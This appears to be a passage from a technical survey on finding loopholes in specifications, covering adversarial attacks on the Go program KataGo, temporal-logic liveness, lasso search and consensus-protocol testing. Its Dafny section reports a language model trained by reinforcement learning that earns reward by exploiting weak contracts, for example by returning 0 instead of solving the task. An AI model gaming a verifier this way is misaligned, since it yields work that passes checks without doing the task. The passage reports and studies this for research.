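They then repeated the training against the patched version and got an adversary that lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and captures the whole ring. It also beat the unpatched program, winning 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 72 percent at 10 million. This "cyclic" attack does not depend on the scoring rule, because KataGo loses the stones under any way of counting. The reward for winning was the same for both kinds of attack, so the training could not distinguish a loophole from an ordinary blunder.

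The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patch prevented the program from passing in such positions, and another adversary learned to set them up. In one example, the unpatched KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one has to play and loses by 25.5.

Later defences concentrated on the cyclic attack. KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained KataGo and two defences of their own: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained adversaries still beat all three. One won 91 percent of games at 512 visits with a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against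 repeating positions.

### A program verifier as the reward

Dafny is a programming language whose methods can carry contracts. A "requires" clause states what the method may assume about its inputs, and an "ensures" clause states what must be true of its result. The verifier tries to prove that every permitted input leads to a permitted result. The outcome of this check is an attractive reward for a learner because it needs no human graders and covers all permitted inputs instead of a sample.

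In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan used this reward to train an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Each task described a programming exercise in words, gave the contract and left the method body empty. The model wrote eight bodies per task. A body received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. Any attempt to change the contract or switch off the proof also received 0. Over roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

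Some of this progress came from loopholes in the contracts. One task, about packing cowbells, had a contract that only required the result to be at least zero, and the model's entire solution was to return 0, which does not solve the exercise at all. In another, the contract mentioned a helper function that computed the remaining area of a farm, and the model simply called the helper. This case is milder because the program returns the correct area, and it falls short only if the model was meant to work out the calculation itself.

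Tan found these cases by reading outputs, because the automatic checks do not catch weak contracts. The logs contained the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks at each checkpoint. The verified answers were often very short, and they changed less and less from one checkpoint to the next. These five tasks, under 2 percent of the held-out set, are enough to show that the model exploited weak contracts, but are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from doing so.

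Tan then used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to filter the Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark. It rated each task for difficulty, for how well the contract matched the description, and for how much of the solution the contract gave away. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. In a new run on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from the earlier run does not measure how much loopholes had contributed to the earlier reward, because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan also changed the output format.

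### Rewarding contracts that rule something out

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the reverse task, writing a contract for a finished program. If the verifier were the only source of reward, the model could always write "ensures true", which every program satisfies. *SpecRL* therefore also scores each contract that passes the verifier by the share of wrong input-output pairs it rejects. To create these pairs before training, a language model proposes inputs, the program computes the correct outputs, and the language model replaces those outputs with wrong ones.

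Their example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weak contract in the table applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
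| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| Score | | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The contract "ensures true" rejects nothing, so it scores 0, below any verified contract that rejects even one wrong pair. On a benchmark unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a verification rate about 50 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained only to imitate examples. Its contracts also scored 26 percent higher on rejecting wrong outputs.

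The score measures how closely a contract fits the program, and the program may itself be wrong. Given the cowbell program that always returns 0, the method would favour a contract saying that the result is always 0. If the program is trustworthy, the same test can check a contract that somebody else wrote. For example, a correct cowbell program and a single wrong output, such as the correct result plus one, would have shown that the contract "at least zero" was too weak.

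### What carries over to temporal logic

A Go score depends on the final position, and the Dafny contracts in these examples relate a program's inputs to its result, so neither describes an order of events over time. Both give the learner a definite verdict, since two passes end a game and the verifier either accepts a program or does not. The courier's rule G(request → F delivered) has no definite verdict while a request is open.

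The same procedure applies if a reward machine replaces the Go score or the verifier. Suppose a courier gets the same reward for delivering one parcel after ten requests as for delivering ten. A courier trained on that reward has no reason to deliver the other nine, and the Go and Dafny results suggest that it could quickly learn to skip them. A person or a second check still has to detect the nine missing parcels. The training reward also has to match the formula. For example, discounting later rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

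Huang and colleagues' test has a counterpart here too, and it needs no training. Suppose a log contains ten requests and ten deliveries, the last of them after the final request. If we delete every delivery except that one and assume that no more requests follow, the formula is still true, so it does not require a separate delivery for each request.

### Why a failed search proves little

If training finds no exploit, the specification may be sound, or the training may have been too short or stuck in a local optimum. KataGo at 32 visits was safe from the pass adversary, but the cyclic adversary, which took about a hundred times as much compute to train, beat KataGo even at 10 million visits.

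Tseng and colleagues saw the same thing within one experiment. They alternated nine times between hardening KataGo and training an adversary against it. The adversaries did poorly in rounds five, six and eight, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. But the ninth-round adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all the hardened versions, including those three. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that these three versions were no more robust than the last one and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck during training.

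An attacker's training settings also affect how well it does. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defended agents against 432 attackers, all trained by the same method but with different settings. The strongest 5 percent of attackers overlapped little from one defence to the next, so an attacker that fails may only need to be retrained with different settings.

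Rare exploits are hard to learn for a further reason, which Tan's thesis puts into a formula. The training method compares the attempts within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which all attempts earn the same reward. If each attempt verifies with probability p and the reward is simply yes or no, a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

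For groups of eight, this is 99 percent if p is one half, but only 0.8 percent if p is one in a thousand. Suppose the model can succeed at a task only by using an exploit that it tries once in a thousand attempts. Tan's first run went through its training tasks about 13 times, with eight attempts at each task per pass, so it would have had roughly a 10 percent chance of ever trying that exploit.

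### No direct comparison of the three searches

No published study seems to apply falsification, lasso search and adversarial policies to the same faulty specifications, although a more thorough search might find one.

In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for starting positions from which a team of trained agents that share one reward does badly. Their method runs a test only if the agents disagree about how much reward to expect, for example if one predicts 100 and another 20. In most configurations they tried across four simulated environments, this exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm alone.

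Gross and colleagues count a run as a failure when its reward falls below a threshold, so a team that exploits a loophole in the reward would score high and pass. The study uses neither temporal-logic formulas nor lasso search.

Comparing the three searches directly would require specifications with known loopholes, a shared oracle and a common measure of effort. Falsification studies count simulations and Wang and colleagues count GPU days, while a lasso search examines the states of a model that somebody has to build first.

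## An arbiter that never grants: why finite tests cannot refute a postponed obligation

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection, such as a computer's memory bus. A device raises a request, and at some later step the arbiter answers with a grant. The usual requirement has the same form as the courier's delivery rule:

G(request → F grant)

An arbiter that never grants anything violates this formula in every run that contains a request, but no finite test can show the violation. Any finite trace u can be extended with the label {grant} repeated forever. Every request in u then has a grant after it, and no new requests arrive, so the infinite trace satisfies the formula. Every finite trace therefore has a satisfying continuation, which means the formula is a liveness property and has no bad prefix.

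A test cannot confirm the formula either. If u continues with {request} at every step, no grant ever comes and the infinite trace violates the formula. Amjad and colleagues give both continuations and conclude that no runtime monitor will be useful for this requirement. A runtime monitor is a program that reads the trace of a running system and outputs "true" or "false" once the trace so far determines whether the formula holds, and a question mark until then. For the arbiter, it would output question marks forever. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a prefix "ugly" if no continuation ever leads to a verdict. Under the arbiter's formula, every finite trace is ugly, including the empty one.

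### A slow arbiter and a dead one

Suppose one arbiter grants each request a million steps after it arrives, and another never grants any. Both receive the same requests, and the test stops before the first grant is due. The two logs are identical, but only the second arbiter violates the formula. Anyone who must pass or fail an arbiter from the log alone, whether by robustness or expert judgement, will give both the same verdict and be wrong about one of them.

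A test of two million steps distinguishes these two arbiters. But in that test, the arbiter that never grants produces the same log as one that waits three million steps, and for a test of any length, some slower arbiter produces the same log and satisfies the formula. Choosing better inputs does not help, because a falsifier controls when requests arrive but not what happens after the simulation stops.

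The formula accepts a delay of a million steps, but whether that is too long depends on the system. A million steps take a hundredth of a second in a circuit that runs at 100 million steps per second, and eleven and a half days for a courier that records one label per second.

Deferral therefore needs two remedies. A lasso search can find the dead arbiter, which violates the formula, if there is a finite model of the circuit. No search for violations will find the slow arbiter, because it satisfies the formula, so if its owner objects to the delay, the formula has to change.

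Finite tests still cannot refute the requirement when it asks only for a probable grant. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) studies requirements such as "with probability at least one half, a grant eventually comes". It evaluates them on the tree of all possible runs and the probabilities of its branches. Even a tester who knew the whole tree down to step n could not refute such a requirement, because every branch might contain a grant further down. For similar reasons, the paper adds, statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from many sampled runs, is limited to safety properties.

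### Formulas with some bad prefixes

Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi (2015), in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, call a property counterable if it has at least one bad prefix, which is a finite trace with no satisfying continuation. A property is counterable exactly when it is not a liveness property, because liveness means that every finite trace has a satisfying continuation.

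Counterability is a weaker condition than safety, which requires every violating trace to begin with a bad prefix. The formula ¬grant U reset requires the arbiter to reset eventually and to grant nothing before then. A run that grants at step 3 without having reset by then is a bad prefix. An arbiter that never grants or resets also violates the formula, but no finite part of its run shows this. A falsifier can therefore find an early grant but not a missing reset, so passing many tests is evidence only about early grants.

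Even when a bad prefix exists, it may be too long for any test to reach. Kupferman and Vardi prove that the shortest bad prefix of a safety formula can be exponentially long in the length of the formula, and that for counterable formulas in general it can be doubly exponential. They also resolve an open problem by proving that deciding whether an LTL formula is a liveness property takes memory exponential in the formula's length in the worst case. The arbiter's formula is an easy case, because the same continuation extends every prefix to a run that satisfies the formula.

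### What knowledge of the system adds

The proof allowed anything to happen after u, including an endless series of grants, but a particular arbiter may be unable to produce that continuation. Kupferman and Vardi therefore define bad prefixes relative to a system. A finite run of the system is a relative bad prefix if none of its continuations within that system satisfies the formula. In their example, some input sequence leads a system into an error state in which it stops sending responses. The run up to that state is conclusive, even though "a response eventually follows every request" is a liveness property. They consider such a prefix more helpful to an engineer than a lasso, which shows only one faulty run.

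Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper's *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* compares two versions of a small server. The server answers a request with a result if its resource is free and rejects the request if the resource is locked. The requirement is G F result, meaning that the server must keep returning results forever. In the correct version, the resource may stay locked forever while the server rejects every request. This run violates the requirement, but it has no relative bad prefix, because the resource could become free at any time. In the faulty version, nothing can free a locked resource, so the single event "lock" is a relative bad prefix.

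Both servers can produce the log "lock, request, reject, request, reject", so a tester needs sufficiently detailed state diagrams to tell them apart. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper show that both servers reduce to the same diagram if one keeps only the actions request, result and reject.

The tester must also be able to tell which state the system is in. Kupferman and Vardi assume that every state has a different label. If a jammed arbiter and a busy one both output nothing, a log with no output can't show that the arbiter is jammed, even with a perfect model. A warning light that comes on when the arbiter jams would let the tester distinguish the two. But the verdict would still depend on the model. If the real circuit has a timer that restarts a jammed arbiter after an hour, and the model omits it, the supposed bad prefix is a false alarm.

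Sometimes a system could still satisfy the requirement, but the probability that it will is zero. Suppose a faulty start leaves the arbiter in a degraded mode, which a status light shows. In this mode each request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming the arbiter permanently, and requests keep arriving. The faulty start is not a relative bad prefix, because the arbiter might never jam. But the chance that it handles 1,000 requests without jamming is 37 percent, for 10,000 requests it is below 0.005 percent, and for infinitely many it is zero. Kupferman and Vardi call such a start a probabilistic bad prefix relative to the system, meaning that a random continuation satisfies the formula with probability zero.

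They prove that in a finite-state system, a random run that violates the formula almost surely begins with such a prefix, so a search for one has a good chance of succeeding. They also show that the exact probabilities do not matter as long as the possible transitions stay the same. The tester needs to know that a degraded arbiter can jam at any request, but not how often it does.

That is convenient, but it limits what the verdict means. If the chance of jamming were one in a billion and a request came every second, the faulty start would still be a probabilistic bad prefix, yet the arbiter would run for about 32 years on average before it jammed. For such cases, Kupferman and Vardi offer a graded version. The user sets a threshold, say 5 percent, and gets a shortest run after which the formula holds with a probability below that threshold.

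Probability without a model of the system does not help detect that the arbiter never grants. If coin flips decided whether each label contained a request or a grant, grants would occur infinitely often, so the formula would hold with probability one after any prefix.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

A tester without a model usually adds a deadline, like the courier's ten minutes. The formula becomes G(request → F[0,T] grant), and a missed deadline is a bad prefix. Many systems already have real deadlines, and *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) gives "every request is answered within 745 ms" as an example. A finite test still cannot confirm that the new formula always holds, because a later request might wait too long, but falsification only needs violations to be detectable in a finite trace.

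The chasing-cars requirement CC4, from the benchmark set of Khandait and colleagues, shows what a finite violation can look like:

G[0,65] F[0,30] G[0,5](gap ≥ 8)

The gap between the last two cars must repeatedly stay at or above 8 for five seconds. Suppose it dips below 8 for an instant at seconds 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Every five-second stretch that begins in the first 30 seconds then contains a dip, so the run is a bad prefix by second 30, even though the gap was wide almost all the time. Without the bound on F, the same dips would not refute the requirement, because the gap might widen to at least 8 at second 40 and stay there.

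The bounds also determine how long a complete test takes. If the middle bound were 300 seconds instead of 30, each complete test would take 370 seconds instead of 100.

Choosing T for the arbiter involves a similar trade-off. Suppose most grants come within 40 steps, a grant may reasonably take 300 while a device finishes a long transfer, and the owner would object to a wait of 900.

| Deadline T | Grant after 300 steps (acceptable) | Grant after 900 steps (unwanted) | No grant ever | Steps to run after the last request |
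|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | violation | violation | violation | 50 |
| 500 | pass | violation | violation | 500 |
| 5,000 | pass | pass | violation | 5,000 |

With T = 50, a falsifier may return the harmless long transfer as a counterexample and stop. With T = 5,000, the unwanted delay passes, and the test has to run a hundred times as long after the last request. A deadline of 500 works well only because no wait in the example falls between 300 and 900 steps. If a wait of 300 steps is acceptable during a long transfer but not when the bus is idle, no single deadline separates the two cases. The author then has to state more of the intent by adding a condition to the formula.

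### Promptness: a bound that nobody names

The specification's author may not know a suitable T, because it can depend on a system that nobody has built yet. In *From Liveness to Promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Moshe Vardi observe that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound", even when they cannot say what the bound is. They add an operator to LTL, Fp, or "promptly eventually". A system satisfies G(request → Fp grant) if there is some number k such that, in every run, a grant follows each request within k steps. With the ordinary F, every wait must be finite, but no single bound has to cover them all.

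The arbiter that takes a million steps is prompt, with k = 1,000,000. An arbiter that takes one step for the first request, two for the second, and so on satisfies the ordinary formula but is not prompt. So promptness excludes waits that grow without limit but allows a fixed wait that is far too long for the owner.

Kupferman and colleagues also show that a set of runs can fail promptness even when no single run looks wrong. In a version of their example adapted to the arbiter, a circuit resets itself at most once, at an unpredictable moment. Every run satisfies F G ¬reset ("eventually there are no more resets"), and the wait until then is finite in each run. But for any proposed bound k, some run resets after step k, so no single bound holds for all runs.

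Testing can neither establish nor refute promptness. Suppose 10,000 tests of an arbiter produce waits of at most 900 steps. The next run might contain a longer wait, so the tests do not establish that 900 is a bound. They do not refute promptness either, since a bound of 900 or more may well hold. If a test ends with a request that has been open for 5,000 steps, the tester learns only that any valid bound must be larger than 5,000. The same log would be a counterexample to a fixed deadline of 500 steps.

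Given a finite model, however, a program can refute promptness. Kupferman and colleagues' method divides each run into alternating green and red blocks and checks whether each prompt obligation is met within two blocks. If no block is longer than k steps, no wait is longer than 2k. The program then looks for a run that fails this check and in which every block contains some state twice. The steps between the two occurrences form a loop, which the system can repeat any number of times. Repeating these loops makes the blocks, and therefore the wait, longer than any proposed bound, so no bound exists. The worst-case complexity is no higher than that of checking an ordinary LTL formula.

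A simpler loop argument lets a tester refute even the ordinary formula if the tester knows the maximum number of states the arbiter can have. Suppose the maximum is 1,000, and a log shows a request followed by 1,000 further steps without a grant. Over those 1,001 steps, the arbiter must have been in some state twice. If the devices repeat the signals they sent between those two visits, the arbiter can repeat the loop forever without granting anything. It therefore has a run that violates G(request → F grant), even if the logged run would have ended with a grant. The tester can conclude this without observing the states. The slow arbiter from earlier does not contradict the argument, because it needs about a million states to count to a million.

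This works only for small systems. Every bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, and for an arbiter with 64 bits, a long enough test would take about 585 years at a billion steps per second. The argument also assumes that the system is free to repeat the loop forever. Many models have a scheduler that decides which process runs next and a fairness assumption that every process eventually gets a turn. This assumption rules out an endless loop in which the arbiter never gets its turn, so a long wait does not refute the formula. Promptness usually fails in such a model, because the scheduler can delay the arbiter for any finite number of steps. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) therefore assumes bounded fairness, which limits how long the scheduler may pass over a process.

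## Consensus protocols and hybrid systems: searching for a loop instead of a finite failure

To find an arbiter that never grants requests, lasso search searches the system's state diagram for a path into a loop where a request stays open. It returns the path and the loop.

### Lasso search on a four-state arbiter

Suppose a camera and a disk share a memory bus. The arbiter below has four states, and the labels record only the camera's requests and grants.

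| State | Label | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| idle | {} | idle, asked |
| asked | {request} | granting, busy |
| busy (serving the disk while the camera waits) | {} | asked |
| granting | {grant} | idle |

The requirement is again G(request → F grant). The search has four steps.

1. Negate the formula. A run violates the requirement if, at some step, there is a request and no grant comes then or later: F(request ∧ G ¬grant).
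2. Build a Büchi automaton for the negated formula. This is a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. It accepts a trace if it can read the trace in a way that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough here. The automaton starts in "watching", where it can stay whatever it reads. On a label with a request and no grant, it may instead move to "open", the accepting state, which amounts to guessing that this request will never get a grant. It stays in "open" until it reads a grant, which leaves it with no move, so the guess fails.
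3. Form the product of the arbiter and the automaton. Each product state is a pair, such as (asked, watching), and the automaton reads the arbiter's current label as the arbiter moves on. Seven of the eight pairs are reachable from (idle, watching).
4. Look for a reachable cycle that contains a pair with "open".

For this arbiter, the search returns:

- Stem: (idle, watching), (asked, watching)
- Loop: (busy, open), (asked, open), then back to (busy, open)

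The camera keeps sending requests, and the arbiter serves the disk every time. The run's labels are {}, {request}, followed by {}, {request} repeated forever.

If an engineer changes the arbiter so that "busy" always leads to "granting", the product can only move from (busy, open) to (granting, open). The automaton has no move there, so no cycle contains "open". The search covers every reachable pair, so the absence of such a cycle proves that the requirement holds in every run of the model.

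### Why a finite system always has a loop to find

A violating run passes through accepting pairs infinitely often, so it must return to one of them, just as the arbiter with at most 1,000 states had to revisit a state. The part before the first visit to that pair is the stem, and the part between the first and second visits is the loop. The system can repeat this loop forever, which is also a violation. A lasso therefore exists whenever a violating run does, even if that run never settles into a repeating pattern. Konnov, Lazić and colleagues (2016), in *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification*, credit this result to Vardi and Wolper.

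Many verification tools can check only whether a system can reach a bad state. *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the liveness-to-safety translation, which turns the search for a loop into this kind of check. The translation adds a flag and a copy of every state variable. At any accepting pair, the search may save the current state in the copy and switch on the flag, after which the copy never changes. A bad state is one where the flag is on and the current state equals the copy.

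| Step | Current pair | Flag | Saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (idle, watching) | off | none |
| 1 | (asked, watching) | off | none |
| 2 | (busy, open) | off, switches on as the system leaves | saves this pair |
| 3 | (asked, open) | on | (busy, open) |
| 4 | (busy, open) | on | (busy, open): match |

The enlarged system therefore has a finite failure exactly when the original has a violating lasso. It also needs more state, so a product with 20 bits of state becomes one with 41.

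An algorithm called rlive finds loops in finite systems without the copy. It looks for a path to any accepting pair, then for a path from there to another, and repeats. If it reaches a pair that is already on its current path, it has found a loop. If it can't find another accepting pair, it marks the states it has ruled out as "shoals", backs up, and avoids them from then on. On the corrected arbiter, it reaches (busy, open) and then (granting, open), finds no further accepting pair, marks both, and ends with a proof that no accepting loop exists.

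### HotStuff: looking for loops with only part of the state

These methods assume a complete state diagram, which engineers rarely have for a program running on several computers. Decouchant, Ozkan and Zhou (2023), in *Liveness Checking of the HotStuff Protocol Family*, searched for loops in such programs using only part of their state. HotStuff is a consensus protocol, which lets computers agree on a sequence of decisions even if some computers fail or send contradictory messages. Here the decisions are blocks of transactions in a blockchain. Safety requires that correct computers never decide differently, and liveness requires that the protocol always eventually makes progress.

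Decouchant and colleagues tested three protocols whose properties researchers already knew. HotStuff is safe and live if the network eventually delivers messages in time. 2-Phase HotStuff, a simplified version, is safe but not live. An early version of Sync HotStuff is neither safe nor live.

2-Phase HotStuff can fail with only four processes, one of them faulty, when each decision requires three votes. A process that "locks" on a block rejects conflicting blocks unless it learns of newer support for them. While the faulty process is leader, it gets one honest process to lock on block B1. A delayed message keeps the next leader from learning about B1, and the other two honest processes lock on a conflicting block, B2. If the faulty process then stays silent, B1 can get only one vote and B2 only two, so no block ever reaches three.

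The deadlock is a lasso whose loop consists of new leaders failing one after another while the faulty process stays silent. It is not a relative bad prefix in Kupferman and Vardi's sense, because some continuation makes progress. The faulty process could still cast the third vote for B2.

To produce such situations, the tests used Twins, a tool that imitates a faulty process by running two copies of it under one identity. Twins also splits the network into groups that cannot communicate. After each round of the protocol, a monitor recorded a partial state, made up of the last block each process had prepared, the block it was locked on and the last block it had executed. The monitor marked this state as "hot" if correct processes held conflicting locks, no locked block could still collect enough votes, and a correct process had not executed a block.

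A repeated partial state can be a false alarm because it omits messages in transit. Two moments may look identical even though, in the second, a message that will end the deadlock is about to arrive. The original method of partial-state caching therefore replays the suspected loop under a scheduler that controls every event, and reports the loop only if the replay succeeds. Twins cannot control individual messages, so instead of replaying loops, Decouchant and colleagues merged the partial states from all test runs into one graph, with an edge for each observed transition, and looked for cycles of hot states. Merging makes real loops easier to find, but a cycle in the graph is only a candidate, because if one test moves from S1 to S2 and another from S2 to S1, the graph contains a cycle that neither test followed.

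They compared this method with two others. A timeout reports any run that does not reach consensus within a set number of seconds. The "temperature" method counts consecutive hot states and reports a run when the count reaches a threshold. For tests of 20 rounds, the table gives the share of runs reported and, in brackets, the share of those reports that were false.

| Method | HotStuff | 2-Phase HotStuff | Early Sync HotStuff |
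|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest timeout | 95.7% (100%) | 78.8% (97.6%) | 34.2% (95.3%) |
| Longest timeout | 90.6% (100%) | 46.5% (77.9%) | 16.7% (81.2%) |
| Temperature, threshold 5 | 0 | 1.92% (0) | 1.9% (3.6%) |
| Temperature, threshold 15 | not reported | 0.17% (0) | 0.1% (0) |
| Lasso search | 0 | 2.04% (0) | 1.6% (3.4%) |

The timeouts did badly because many test scenarios split the network so that no block could collect enough votes. HotStuff is not guaranteed to make progress under those conditions, but a timeout still reports the lack of progress as a protocol bug. The temperature method avoids most of these false alarms, but unlike lasso search, it needs a threshold, which is still a deadline. Raising the threshold from 5 to 15 cut the reports on 2-Phase HotStuff by a factor of 11, since a 20-round test leaves little time for 15 hot rounds in a row.

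Lasso search found the known failures of 2-Phase HotStuff and Sync HotStuff, and the study reports no new bugs. The search needed little time or memory. The tests of 2-Phase HotStuff took 52 minutes on a laptop with lasso search, compared with 51 minutes with the lower temperature threshold and 81 with the longest timeout. No experiment used more than 65 megabytes of memory.

The low false-alarm rates are weaker evidence than they look, because Decouchant and colleagues counted a report as false if the processes did not hold conflicting locks. Conflicting locks are also part of the definition of a hot state, so a method that reports only hot states will rarely produce a "false" report. The same figures imply that the longest timeout correctly reported about 10 percent of the runs of 2-Phase HotStuff (22.1 percent of 46.5 percent), five times as many as lasso search. Decouchant and colleagues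 do not discuss this difference. Some of these runs may have had conflicting locks and still been able to recover, or lasso search may have missed real deadlocks.

All these tests used one small group of processes, and a protocol that works for five might fail for fifty. Konnov and colleagues address this for algorithms in which a process waits for a certain number of messages, such as one from every process except the few that may be faulty. They count how many processes are in each local state instead of tracking each process. They prove that if such an algorithm violates a requirement in their fragment of LTL, it has a counterexample whose length does not depend on the number of processes. A program can therefore check all group sizes with a limited number of queries. Their program verified safety and liveness for ten published algorithms, while earlier methods could handle only two of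 them.

### MaceMC: very long runs instead of loops

In *Life, Death, and the Critical Transition*, Killian, Anderson and colleagues (2007) looked for liveness bugs by searching for dead states instead of loops. Their tool, MaceMC, runs the actual code of a distributed system in a simulated network. For a requirement that something must always eventually happen, they call a state live if that thing is happening now, transient if it is not but still could, and dead if it never can again. Dead states correspond to relative bad prefixes.

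MaceMC first tries every possible order of events to a depth of at most about 25 to 30. From each state at that depth, it continues with a random run of tens or hundreds of thousands of events. If the run never reaches a live state, MaceMC reports a suspected violation. In samples from four systems, every run reached a live state within 10,000 events, so a run that has not done so after 80,000 is probably stuck.

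A log of 80,000 events is hard to read, so MaceMC also looks for the critical transition, the step at which recovery became impossible. It starts up to 60 new random runs from an earlier point in the original run. If any of them reaches a live state, the system could still recover at that point, so the critical transition comes later. MaceMC repeats this test in a binary search until it has narrowed the critical transition down to one step.

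One bug was in RandTree, a program that connects computers in a tree. Computer A accepted C as its child and sent a confirmation. C restarted, lost its memory, ignored the confirmation when it arrived and joined the tree under D. A then listed C as its child forever. The critical transition was when C ignored the confirmation, and the fix was for C to reply that A should remove C as its child.

| System | Liveness bugs | Safety bugs |
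|---|---|---|
| MaceTransport (message delivery) | 5 | 6 |
| RandTree (tree of computers) | 12 | 5 |
| Pastry (ring of computers) | 5 | 0 |
| Chord (ring of computers) | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 31 | 21 |

Killian and colleagues had already debugged every system except Chord by hand. The median search took about five minutes, and finding the critical transition took a median of about nine more. They had seen no false alarms, but MaceMC never proves that a state is dead, so it would classify an arbiter as dead if it took a million steps to grant a request.

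MaceMC is also unlikely to find the loop in the four-state arbiter. Every state of the arbiter is live or transient, because it can always choose the camera next time. If the simulation chooses between the camera and the disk with equal probability, the chance that it refuses the camera 100 times in a row is less than one in 10^30. To save time, MaceMC abandons any run that returns to a previously visited state, without checking whether the repetition is a violating loop.

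### Violations that never repeat a state

Suppose an arbiter counts how many steps a request has waited and never grants it. Its states are (waiting, 0), (waiting, 1), (waiting, 2) and so on. The run violates the requirement, but no state ever repeats, so there is no lasso to find. A 64-bit counter would eventually return to zero, but only after 2^64 steps.

One remedy is to ignore the counter, which leaves a loop from "waiting" to "waiting". But suppose another arbiter picks a number when a request arrives, counts down, and grants at zero. It answers every request, but ignoring its counter makes it appear to have the same loop. A tool therefore has to check whether the system can follow the loop forever.

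rlive-inf, the 2025 extension of rlive to infinite-state systems, starts by describing each state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the counter is at least 1", and searches for a loop in those descriptions. When it finds one, it looks for a matching loop of actual states. If there is none, either the system cannot go round the loop some particular number of times, or it can go round any finite number of times but not forever, as with the countdown. In the first case, the tool adds facts that exclude the loop. In the second, it looks for a quantity that decreases and cannot do so forever. In the countdown, the counter falls and never goes below zero, which excludes the loop and proves that a grant always comes.

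Cimatti and colleagues tested rlive-inf on 835 problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each. It solved 613, proving the requirement in 480 cases and finding a violation in 133. The best earlier method, an infinite-state version of the liveness-to-safety translation, solved 591. On problems that both solved, rlive-inf was 6.47 times as fast on average. Each method solved some problems that the other could not, and together they solved 647.

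Like the older method, rlive-inf can miss a proof when a quantity falls over a whole loop but rises during one step of it. It also reports only violations with a lasso of actual states, which is its main limitation for finding loopholes. The arbiter with the growing counter has no such lasso, and no decreasing quantity can exclude the loop, so the search never ends.

### A bouncing ball: loops between regions

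In *Proving the existence of fair paths in infinite-state systems*, Cimatti, Griggio and Magnago show how to prove a violation in which no state repeats. They look for a loop between regions, which are sets of states described by a formula. A "fair path" is an infinite run that meets a chosen condition infinitely often. When the goal is to disprove a requirement, the condition is that the run reaches an accepting state, which a violation must do infinitely often.

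Their example is a ball that loses some speed at every bounce. The requirement, deliberately false, is that the ball does not bounce upwards infinitely often. The model contains a counter c that increases by one at each bounce, so no state repeats. With g for gravity, the two regions are:

- Rising: the ball is on the ground with upward speed g/(2c), and c is at least 1.
- Landing: the ball is on the ground with downward speed g/(2c), and c is at least 1.

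From "rising", the ball flies for 1/c seconds and comes down at the speed it went up, which puts it in "landing". The bounce then multiplies its speed by c/(c + 1), giving an upward speed of g/(2(c + 1)). This is the formula for "rising" with c + 1 in place of c, so the ball is back in "rising" but in a different state.

The argument works because every state in one region has a next state in the other. The abstract loops of rlive-inf do not guarantee this, since a step between two groups of states may be possible from only some states in the first group. A proof of a violation must also show that the system can reach the regions from its starting state and that the loop includes the condition that has to recur. For the arbiter with the growing counter, the single region "a request is open, and the counter is at least zero" is enough, because every state in it has a next state in the same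 region and none contains a grant.

In a hybrid system, an infinite run is a valid counterexample only if it also takes infinite time. The ball's flights last 1, 1/2, 1/3 seconds and so on, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly: a million bounces take about 14 seconds. If each flight lasted half as long as the one before, infinitely many bounces would fit into two seconds, and the run would not be valid. The paper gives a method for excluding such runs, but its prototype, FairFind, does not apply it automatically.

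FairFind found a violating run for all 43 benchmarks, of which 31 came from software and 12 from hybrid or other infinite-state systems. It was the only one of the four tools tested to solve 13 of them, including all nine hybrid ones. But its developers had written an average of five hints per benchmark by hand, each usually describing how one variable behaves in the loop, and FairFind searched for a combination that worked. The other tools had no such hints. Every benchmark had a violation to find, so the results show that the method can express many such violations, but not that it can find them without hints. If no combination of hints works, FairFind gives no answer.

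Earlier work on finding temporal-logic violations in hybrid systems avoided the problem by considering only formulas with finite counterexamples. Plaku et al., for instance, require that once every negation applies directly to a proposition, the formula's only temporal operators are "next", "always" and "release" (a relative of "until" that never requires an event to happen). They also combine an automaton for the negated formula with a simplified model of the system, but their automaton reads finite traces, so the search ends at an accepting state and needs no loop. The restriction on operators excludes "eventually", so it also excludes the paper's own rule for the robotic car.

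### What lasso search needs from the system

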